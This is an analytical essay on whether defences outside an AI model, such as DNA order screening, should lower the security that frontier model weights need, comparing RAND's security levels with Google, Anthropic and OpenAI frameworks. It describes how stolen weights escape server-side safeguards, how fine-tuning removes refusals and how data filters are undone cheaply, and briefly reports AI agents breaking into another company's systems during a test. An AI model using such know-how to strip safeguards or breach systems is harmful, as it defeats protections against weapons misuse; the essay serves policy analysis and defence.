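# Should Defences Outside an AI Model Lower the Security Its Weights Need?

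## Stolen weights, security levels and defences outside the model

The weights of an AI model are the billions of numbers that store what it learned in training. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access, so customers send questions to the company's servers and get answers back without ever holding the model. Weight security means protecting the weights from hackers, spies and the company's own staff. It is expensive, and how much a model needs depends on what a thief could do with a copy. That depends in turn on things no AI company controls, such as whether firms that make DNA to order screen their orders, who can get enriched uranium, and how quickly hospitals and power companies fix flaws in their software. Developers and regulators therefore have to decide whether strong defences outside the model justify weaker protection for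 its weights.

### What a thief gets

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, singled out the weights because they contain the results of nearly all the expensive work that goes into a model. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights pays none of that and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure it had before training began. RAND priced the computing power in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. A developer can't count on keeping the architecture secret, since an engineer can memorise it and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

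Other secrets are less useful on their own. A later RAND study of research know-how, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a stolen training recipe helps only a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, whereas a weight file gives its holder "immediate, deployable capability".

Theft also removes most of the company's model-side safeguards, which include refusals trained into the weights, classifiers that check questions and answers, identity checks and account bans. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes how Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic could do this because the requests passed through a system it oversees. A thief would run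 Claude on other machines, where Anthropic could not see the requests and would have no account to ban. CBS News also reports that users can remove the trained refusals from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A stolen file is no harder to alter than a published one. Outside defences, which are protections that belong neither to the model nor to its provider's service, may still keep the thief from causing harm.

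A company can change a leaked password, but nobody can take back leaked weights. Even if the company trains a new model, the old one keeps working wherever it is. Further copies cost little more than the storage, and the first thief may cause an onward leak by selling the file, giving it away, losing it to a second thief or posting it online. RAND notes that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. Newer models will overtake the stolen one commercially, but if it could help someone make a weapon on the day of the theft, it can still do so ten years later, so whatever obstacles stood in that person's way at the start have to stay in place.

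### Five levels of protection, five classes of attacker

RAND based its security levels on the attackers a system might face. Its team drew on the literature and interviews with 32 experts to list 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Experts then rated from one to five how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. RAND calls these classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines them by people, time and money. It defines each security level, SL1 to SL5, as the protection a system needs against the class with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions of the classes in full.

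| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but real access | A world-renowned criminal hacker group |
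| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources behind them | A foreign intelligence agency on a routine operation |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades | A leading state pursuing one of its few highest priorities |

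The classes describe operations, so one organisation can fall into several. A skilled hacker group counts as OC2 when it attacks without a particular target, and a leading intelligence service may run its ordinary operations at OC4 and a handful at OC5. A developer choosing a security level therefore has to guess how skilled a state's hackers are and how badly the state wants the model.

The security levels are also unevenly spaced. An operation's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold again to OC5. Moving a model from SL5 down to SL4 exposes it to a few very large operations. Moving it from SL4 to SL3 exposes it to a kind of operation that the top cyber nations can each mount more than 100 times a year. Moving it from SL3 to SL2 gives up protection against the company's own employees, since RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model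 for SL2, while calling them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Anyone who proposes a discount, which is a lowering of the required level in return for an outside defence, should say which level it starts from, because dropping one level gives up different protection at each point on the scale.

Reaching a security level does not guarantee protection. RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, but that a system at SL5 could only plausibly be claimed to do so. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, and others thought no system would ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Any argument that depends on the difference between SL4 and SL5 therefore relies on the least settled part of the scale.

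It is fairly clear that higher security levels place a greater burden on developers. The SL3 benchmark has two independent layers of security, SL4 has four, and SL5 has eight and keeps the stored weights on a network cut off from the outside world. RAND warns that even SL4 reduces a developer's productivity and convenience significantly more than the levels below it. This burden makes it tempting to accept a lower security level for the weights when there are defences outside the model.

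RAND's security levels grade protection, but RAND says that they do not by themselves imply what security outcomes anyone should require. RAND also leaves planning for harm after a theft outside its scope, though it calls such planning important. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise describe what it would take to hold off a given attacker and leave others to judge whether that is worth it. A company, regulator or legislature must therefore decide which capability needs which level.

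### The record so far

For the most part, companies have been making that decision themselves. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence that governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a developer will manage risks as its models grow more capable. Most such efforts remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of the practices by law. Bengio and colleagues also report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Any of those safeguards that are on the model side last only while the company alone holds the weights.

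Few leading models are known to have leaked. In 2024 RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. The count does not seem to have grown much since. Around the start of October 2026, Alper wrote for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that there were few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights.

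The same story contrasts this with the many cases of distillation that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* (2026) explains that in distillation, a developer uses a "teacher" model to train a "student" that reproduces its abilities, often at a much lower cost. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, alleges that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models by some such method. RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes because a good enough imitation may be as useful to a thief as the original. But a developer who distils a model works from its answers and never has the weights file, so an allegation of extraction is not evidence that anyone has stolen weights.

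The short list of known thefts offers some reassurance about criminals, because a gang that sells or publishes a leading model tends to leave a trace. It offers very little about states, because the public record would look the same if a state had stolen weights and kept them to itself. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most long-running intrusions by such groups go undiscovered for years.

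Members of Congress do not seem to know much more. According to Alper, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for data on every known attempt to gain illegal access to their weights and for an account of their defences. He feared that a hostile non-state group might use a stolen model to endanger humanity as a whole, and that China might use one to wipe out America's lead in AI. Outside defences address these fears very unevenly. Screening DNA orders, for example, could help with the first but not the second.

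The developers' present security levels are just as unclear. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker goes through RAND's levels, says that the labs' position is not public and gives a personal estimate instead. The speaker adds that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects this to become less common. Under RAND's benchmark for SL2, weights are kept only on servers, so a lab with copies on laptops would fall short of SL2 on that point.

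RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5, the highest security level, was not yet achievable. Since then, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has set out an architecture for SL5 facilities that would run trained models, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has offered a first revision of the requirements. Neither shows that anyone operates such a facility. A company that concludes its model needs SL5 would need years to build it, which is one reason people look to outside defences in the meantime.

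### Two models and a DNA order

Suppose two models would give a malicious person the same help with a biological weapon, and so the same uplift (the increase in someone's chance of causing harm that comes from using the model). In the first model's world, firms that synthesise DNA will ship to anyone who pays, while in the second's, every firm screens every order and refuses the dangerous ones. If the first model needs SL4, is SL3 enough for the second?

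There is a decent argument that defences outside a model should lower the security its weights need. Weight security lowers the chance that a bad actor gets the model, and screening lowers the chance that a bad actor who has the model gets the weapon. Both make the same attack less likely. If we care about how often such attacks happen, it shouldn't matter much which measure prevents them, and the money needed to make both equally strong might prevent more harm if spent elsewhere.

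The argument depends on the DNA order being a chokepoint, a step that most routes to the harm must pass through and that someone can watch or block. But a state laboratory that makes its own DNA doesn't need to place an order, and neither does a thief who wants the model for something else. The same weights that can help with biology may also help with breaking into computer networks, where DNA screening is irrelevant. And if screening lapses three years from now, the developer can raise its security in response, but this helps only if nobody has already taken the weights.

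These objections don't rule out lowering the required security because of outside defences, but they show what the developer would have to find out first, and roughly in what order. The first question is whether outside defences should count at all when a company or regulator sets the level. If they may count, the developer excludes those that stop working once the weights are stolen, such as refusals and account bans. It then asks which thieves the remaining defences constrain, since a measure that stops a criminal may not slow a state. Next, it judges how strong those defences are for each capability separately: biological, nuclear and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, and agents that act on their own. Only then can it calculate how far the required level may fall. Because the same file contains all these capabilities, the one with the weakest defences may set the level for the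 whole file. Any reduction needs conditions, including what would make the developer withdraw it before the weights are stolen.

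## Should outside defences count? The arguments and what company frameworks do

Supporters and opponents of counting outside defences when a company sets a security level mostly agree on the aim of preventing attacks. They disagree about whether a company can know enough about defences it doesn't run, for years ahead, to protect its weights less because of them.

### The case for counting them

Strong security takes money and, more importantly, time. After its agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI isolated the machines on which it trains and tests models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring the models added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them.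 OpenAI took these measures to contain its models rather than to prevent theft, but RAND's higher security levels include similar ones, such as cutting systems off from the internet.

Security could even make the world more dangerous if the time a careful company spends on it lets a less careful rival get ahead. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, rests partly on this argument. The concern is that if one developer pauses to build protections while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The argument also suits a company that would rather not pause.

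Protecting one company's weights doesn't keep a capability scarce for long either, because other developers reach it and some of them publish their weights. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the interval between the first model with a dangerous capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that society should use this interval to build up its resilience. On this view, protecting weights gives society time to build outside defences. Suppose a model that could help with a biological attack appears today, and anyone will be able to download an equally capable one in two years. SL5 protection for the first model wouldn't help prevent an attack in year three, but DNA screening might.

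But Toner's argument favours lowering the security level only once the outside defences work. If criminals steal the model in its third month, the buffer lasts three months, so security matters most while those defences are still being built.

Many harms are also easier to stop outside the model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of phishing. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's. An email filter or browser has a better chance of catching the fraud because it can check the link, and it works whether a person or any model wrote the email. Likewise, a firm can refuse a dangerous DNA order whether the customer has stolen weights, published weights or no model at all. Better security at one developer prevents misuse of that developer's model only.

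*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) sorts such measures into those that avoid a harmful use of AI, those that defend against it and those that remedy the damage. For a biological attack, refusing the DNA order would avoid the harmful use, vaccines would defend against it, and treating the sick would partly remedy the damage. These works all discuss AI policy at large, and none offers a way to work out how far a good email filter should lower the required security level. Still, they make it hard to defend a rule that permanently ties each capability to one level. A model that writes phishing emails is less dangerous when email filters are good, and it would be odd to ignore that when deciding how much protection the model needs.

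### The case against

But a theft of weights can't be undone, so an outside defence has to hold for as long as the stolen model can do harm. Suppose a DNA screening law has a 95% chance each year of surviving elections, budget cuts and court cases. Its chance of surviving ten years in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

A developer also has little control over these defences and may not know what state they are in. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes penetration tests, in which testers attack the company's own infrastructure to find weaknesses it can fix. Google can't run such tests on a DNA supplier in another country or a hospital's IT department, and it may never hear that one of them has dropped a safeguard. A company that weakens its own security because outside defences exist saves money, but if those defences fail, most of the victims are other people. That gives the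 company a reason to be optimistic about defences it hasn't checked.

Promised defences are a worse basis for a discount than existing ones, since they may arrive late or never. Companies have had trouble sticking to plans even for their own safeguards. OpenAI said in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached "Critical" capability, the highest threshold. In August 2026, it had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might already have reached that threshold, but it still described the update as something it would do. Anthropic had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that approach in February 2026 because it thought the overall risk depends on what all developers do. There may be good reasons for both changes. But if companies revise the plans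 for their own safeguards within a few years, they shouldn't treat a government's plan for DNA screening as a working defence.

Defences can also fail together. Two defences that each fail 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons, will both fail 1% of the time. If the same events defeat both, they fail together 10% of the time, and having two is no better than having one. Weight security and DNA screening look fairly independent, since a hacker who gets into a data centre still has to fool a DNA supplier. The outside defences may be less independent of each other, because a capable stolen model could help its holder look for gaps in several of them. An international crisis could also give a state a reason to steal weights just as governments stop cooperating on controls.

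The July break-in led OpenAI to conclude, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone (running a model in a sealed-off environment) to contain highly capable models. It combines several layers, so that when one fails, others can limit the damage. This is a good reason to have defences outside the model, but a weaker reason to lower weight security because of them. A company that weakens its weight security because DNA screening exists loses some of the benefit of having both.

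These objections rule out discounts for defences that nobody has built or tested, but they don't justify ignoring outside defences altogether. Such defences would be hard to ignore anyway, because companies take them into account before they choose a security level. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or beyond remedy. Whether a harm is beyond remedy depends on what society can do about it. When OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities off its main list in 2025, it pointed to physical barriers such as access to fissile material. Google's thresholds depend on how much extra harm a model is expected to cause, which good outside defences reduce. A company that has already counted a defence when judging how dangerous its model is can't fairly count it again when choosing the security level.

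### Google's levels and the reasons for them

Of the three companies, Google goes furthest in matching capabilities to RAND's levels. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, defines five critical capability levels, the points at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For each one, Google recommends a minimum security level for the whole industry and explains the choice. For three of the five, it recommends "SL2+", a level it added to RAND's scale. SL2+ builds on SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, such as background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response.

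| Capability | Level | Google's reason for protecting the weights | Google's reason for not going higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN): helps actors with low to medium resources cause severe harm | SL2+ | Defences against some of these threats are hard to build, so a leak could be highly damaging | The actors who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal weights as an OC3 group could |
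| Cyber: helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause severe harm | SL2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model | Automated cyber-defence and social adaptation could follow a theft, so the cost to innovation is probably not worth it |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory): can systematically change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | SL2+ | None beyond the harm in the definition | The harm comes more slowly, and social defences against large-scale misuse are viable |
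| AI research acceleration: has sped up AI progress substantially | SL3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, with lasting effects on society's ability to adapt | The speed-up comes from models built into a company's workflows, so the weights alone matter less |
| AI research automation: can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | SL4, if the whole field adopts it | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far more dangerous capabilities | None; Google accepts the substantial cost to innovation |

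The first three rows all list SL2+, but for different reasons. For cyber and manipulation, Google relies on outside defences. For CBRN, it relies on the weakness of the likely thieves and concedes that defence is hard. Its published reason for stopping at SL2+ for biological weapons therefore doesn't include DNA screening or controls on materials. If a stronger group stole the weights and passed them to a weaker one, that reason would fail, and Google names no outside defence that would then reduce the risk.

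Google's reason for its cyber level is the closest that any of the three frameworks comes to an explicit discount for outside defences. Google accepts that states may want such a model, but recommends a level that is not meant to stop them. It cites the "potential" for automated defence, which is weaker than saying that such a defence exists. It also expects defenders to respond and adapt after a theft. That works only if somebody notices the theft, and RAND found that long-running intrusions by highly resourced groups mostly go undiscovered for years. Until someone notices, defenders can still prepare for such models in general, but they have no particular reason to hurry.

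Since Google wrote this in April, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) has reported that, in expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The same ability could help defenders find the flaws first. Whether they would fix them fast enough is an empirical question, and Google gives no estimate.

At the top of the table, Google uses the state of outside defences to argue for more security. Its case for SL4 is that theft of a model that automates AI research could be catastrophic if nobody has an effective defence against rapidly improving AI systems. This is consistent with its approach to cyber, where it expects defences and recommends less security. But Google doesn't say what level it would recommend for cyber without outside defences, so readers can't tell whether those defences lower its recommendation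 by one level or three.

Google also treats the levels as flexible. It adopts RAND's goals for each level but not RAND's lists of concrete measures. It says its actual security may often exceed the recommended minimum, but it can also go ahead with less if it judges the security adequate on other grounds.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic also publishes a table of thresholds, with one column for what it plans to do and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. OpenAI's framework has "High" and "Critical" thresholds and doesn't use RAND's levels. The framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

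| Capability | Google | Anthropic, for the industry | Anthropic, its own plan | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of biological or chemical weapon, for people with basic training | SL2+ | Precautions against opportunistic theft | ASL-3 protections | High controls |
| Novel biological or chemical weapons | No separate threshold | Roughly SL4 | At least ASL-3 protections | Critical controls, not specified |
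| Cyberattacks | SL2+ | No threshold | No threshold | High controls; Critical controls not specified |
| Manipulation | SL2+ | No threshold | No threshold | Outside the framework |
| AI research | SL3, then SL4 | Roughly SL4 | Research into much stronger security | High controls; Critical controls not specified |

Anthropic's SL4 for novel weapons and Google's SL2+ cover different threats, so the higher level doesn't by itself show that Anthropic is stricter. Google's CBRN threshold covers actors with low to medium resources, which makes it closer to Anthropic's row for people with basic technical training, where Anthropic asks only for precautions against opportunistic theft. Anthropic's SL4 applies when a well-resourced team could use a model in place of one of a few hundred leading specialists to develop a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19. Google has no separate CBRN threshold for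 that case.

Under Anthropic's outcome-based standard, a developer should make "a strong argument" that theft of the weights won't make the relevant actors significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. In principle, an outside defence could support such an argument, since a thief who can't get the DNA isn't much more likely to cause one. But the measures Anthropic expects a developer to need are restrictions on the model and security for its weights, and it doesn't offer a lower security level in return for DNA screening. A credible safety regime for the industry could lower the level by changing who might steal the weights, rather than what a thief could do with them, because developers inside the regime wouldn't have to treat each other as thieves. Outside such a regime, Anthropic would set security against the strongest plausible attackers.

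Anthropic recommends SL4 for everyone, though, and says it can't commit to following its recommendations on its own. Its own plan for novel weapons is to apply protections at least as strong as those it calls ASL-3. Anthropic's (2026) policy page describes the ASL-3 security measures it planned in 2024, including fake weights to catch intruders and a requirement that more than one person approve access to the real ones. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that this standard should stop. Anthropic reasoned that its biological threat scenarios involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model past its safeguards) than from theft. So a company can settle on less security without citing an outside defence.

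OpenAI leaves even less room for outside defences to lower security requirements. It requires the same security controls for every capability that reaches High, including encryption, strict access limits, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. Better defences against cyberattacks therefore wouldn't lower the security required for a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI wants better outside defences in addition to these controls. It commits to contributing to cyber-defence tools when a model reaches High in cyber, and to pandemic preparedness when one reaches Critical in biology, where it sees few societal safeguards against a novel agent. Anthropic similarly plans to share advice with policymakers on early detection and response for novel weapons.

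The 2025 framework says OpenAI will halt development of Critical models until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical threshold for cyber and said its safeguards were sufficient for release. The safeguards it describes address severe cyber harm from misuse by malicious actors and from unauthorised action by the model itself. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a jailbreak test, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an improvement while OpenAI runs the model, but someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that the company introduced stricter isolation and encrypted its checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. Encryption makes theft harder, but an outsider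 can't tell from it which class of attacker OpenAI expects to stop.

### When a similar model is already available

All three companies could also justify weaker protection by pointing to what other developers have done. Google says it may adjust a recommended security level if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security, because the extra security would then bring little benefit. A discount for outside defences would also lower the level, but it would do so because those defences reduce the danger, not because the dangerous capabilities are already available elsewhere.

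The argument holds if the other model's weights are public, because someone who can download an equally useful model has no need to steal one. But "publicly available" can also describe a model that anyone may use through a company's website while its weights stay private. Google's rules for deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable go further, allowing security that matches what other developers apply to models with similar capabilities or risks, even if those models aren't public.

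The difference matters a lot. Suppose that thieves have a 30% chance of getting a rival's poorly protected private model, and a 5% chance of getting Google's if Google keeps its security at the recommended level. If the two thefts are independent, the chance that they get at least one model is about 34%. If Google weakens its security until its own risk is also 30%, that chance rises to 51%. If the rival had published its weights, the chance would be 100% whatever Google did. A weakly guarded model that nobody has stolen yet is therefore a poor reason to guard another one weakly, and two companies could each use the other's weak security as an excuse for their own.

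OpenAI has a tighter rule. It may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Elsewhere in the framework, "safeguards" includes security controls, so the rule could plausibly cover the weights. Anthropic relies more on disclosure. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic partly justifies going ahead by pointing to other developers, it must explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve.

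OpenAI's condition that it stay ahead of the weaker developer protects better against a race to the bottom than Google's willingness to match. None of these rules specifies how similar two models have to be. An open model might equal a private one at writing software but lag well behind it in biology, so a company would need to compare them separately on each dangerous capability. It would also need to repeat the comparisons, because open models catch up at different speeds.

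### Do social defences limit manipulation?

Google relies most directly on society's own defences when it comes to manipulation. It stops at SL2+ for this capability, arguing that the harm builds up slowly and that social defences against large-scale misuse are viable. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 for partly similar reasons. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that the risks didn't meet its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

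The blogger thezvi accepts in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that many aspects of persuasion are best handled by society, but argues that OpenAI should still track it. He points out that the framework's first version had a Critical threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. His argument seems right, because a company that relies on society's defences needs to know how persuasive its model is to tell whether those defences will work.

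In experiments, conversations with AI models have shifted people's political views. This is evidence against relying on people to resist persuasion on their own, but it doesn't refute Google's claim, which is about large-scale misuse. Google's threshold concerns high-stakes decisions, which are very different from a changed opinion in an experiment, and someone who wants to sway an election with a stolen model still has to reach millions of voters. Social media companies can remove fake accounts, journalists can expose the campaign, and opponents can answer it, perhaps with AI of their own. Experiments on individual conversations can't measure how well these defences work. Google doesn't cite a test of them either, and it calls its whole threshold for manipulation exploratory.

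Google's better argument is therefore that the harm is slow. Society has more time to respond to a manipulation campaign than to an epidemic, if it notices the campaign. But the response has to work even when the developer no longer controls the model. OpenAI's own examples of a societal response are its work with C2PA, an industry body, and its support for state laws on content provenance. Provenance measures are meant to help people see where content came from, but a thief has no reason to label what a stolen model writes.

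## Which defences still work after the weights are stolen

A defence can justify weaker weight security only if it still hinders a thief who has copied the model onto private computers and never contacts the company again. Most of the defences AI companies describe when they explain how they prevent misuse fail this test.

Whether a defence still works after the weights are stolen depends on where it runs and who can change it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards by how much control the developer needs over the machines that run the model. A company can't ban an account or filter an answer on a computer it doesn't control. Refusals and gaps in a model's knowledge are part of the weights, so they don't need that control. The paper covers open-weight models, but a stolen file is as easy to alter as a published one, so research on open models is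 also the best evidence about stolen ones.

| Defence | Where it acts | After a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that check questions and answers | The company's servers | Gone |
| Identity checks, monitoring and account bans | The company's servers | Gone |
| Fixes for newly found jailbreaks | The company's servers | Gone |
| Refusal training | The weights | Copied with the model, but cheap to remove |
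| Unlearning after training | The weights | Copied with the model, but cheap to undo |
| Filtering of the training data | The weights, as missing knowledge | Lasts until the thief retrains the model or supplies the missing documents |
| Suppression during training | The weights, as missing knowledge | As for filtering, but retraining takes longer |
| Hardware lock | Scrambled weights and a matching chip | Works only if the thief has the scrambled copy and no way to use or imitate the chip |
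| Screening of DNA orders | DNA suppliers | Remains |
| Controls on nuclear material and chemicals | Governments and suppliers | Remain |
| Software patches | The victims' computers | Remain wherever someone has installed them |

In the last three rows, "remain" means only that the theft doesn't switch the defence off. It may still fail against a particular thief. Licence terms hardly count as a defence, because a thief hasn't accepted them, and even people who have may break them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

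### Safeguards on the company's servers

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) shows how much of a company's protection can sit outside the weights. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it used separate language models as classifiers to check questions and answers and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. It also monitored conversations afterwards, paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, and aimed to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of finding one. None of these protections are in Claude's weights, so a thief could hold the long, repeated conversations that Anthropic considers most useful to someone building a weapon.

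The company also can't fix jailbreaks on a stolen copy or ban someone who keeps trying them, as it can on its own service. The copy doesn't change unless the thief changes it, so a jailbreak that works once will keep working.

A stolen model keeps its trained refusals, but a thief can remove them by fine-tuning, which means further training on a chosen set of examples. Anthropic expects fine-tuning to remove safeguards so easily that a model might be unable to pass its misuse tests if its weights were public.

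Dombrowski and colleagues measured how much more dangerous models become when their refusals are removed. They tested models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Their score multiplies the share of dangerous requests that a model answers by its accuracy on harmless questions about related subjects. For example, a model that gets 70% of the questions right but answers only 5% of dangerous requests scores 3.5%. If it answers 95% of them once the refusals are removed, it scores 66.5%. In the tests, the gap between the two scores widened as models grew, because larger models contain more knowledge for refusals to block.

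### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Data filtering, in which the developer removes documents about a dangerous subject before training, should last longer because a thief can't uncover knowledge the model never had.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter looked for terms linked to biological threats and removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier for a second look, which added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of biothreat-related knowledge, and their unrelated abilities didn't suffer.

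The researchers then imitated a thief by training the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models whose developers had added protections after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly wore down circuit breaking, one such protection, which scrambles a model's internal handling of harmful text.

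But a filtered model can still use information in documents it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave theirs a scientific abstract containing the answer, it did well on their questions. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood further training and supplied documents together. They point out that someone who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. That is fair for a single fact, but less reassuring for a model that can read hundreds of papers and explain how to apply them. Multiple-choice tests on a small model can't show how much of that help would remain.

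Resistance to 305 million tokens is also less impressive than it sounds. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack costs about $50, based on the running times that O'Brien and colleagues reported. They estimate that undoing the safeguard would cost less than $100 for someone who already has suitable text and knows how to train a model.

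Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and some with viral proteins removed. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. As model size increased, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Training on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance, and the most expensive recovery cost between $47 and $79 in computing time. These tests measure prediction, and Maiwald and colleagues don't claim to know how much real danger the restored performance brings. They conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself.

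To fully undo a data filter, the thief needs the data it removed. Most protein data is public, but restricting access to the most dangerous parts would make the filter harder to undo, and this outside defence would still work after the theft. It would be incomplete, because in some tests further training on permitted data alone closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap with the original unfiltered model.

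It is also unclear how well filtering works outside biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) asks whether it can limit a model's hacking skills, since attackers and defenders draw on much the same knowledge. Filtering out everything useful to an attacker would probably produce a model that is bad at programming. The same paper cites a finding that one form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and asks whether models could piece together dangerous abilities from harmless documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds practical problems, such as the cost of filtering huge datasets and the mistakes that filters make. Because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents, Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tries to preserve more of the useful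 text by removing individual tokens.

### Making a model forget

With unlearning, the developer trains the model on everything and then tries to remove the dangerous knowledge. One common method, RMU, pushes the model's internal representation of a subject towards random noise. Unlearning takes much less compute than training a new model, but a little further training usually brings the knowledge back.

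In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried suppressing the knowledge during training. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, using medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to match a model trained on unfiltered data.

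| Method | Tokens to recover, 113 million parameters | Tokens to recover, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering, then unlearning with RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

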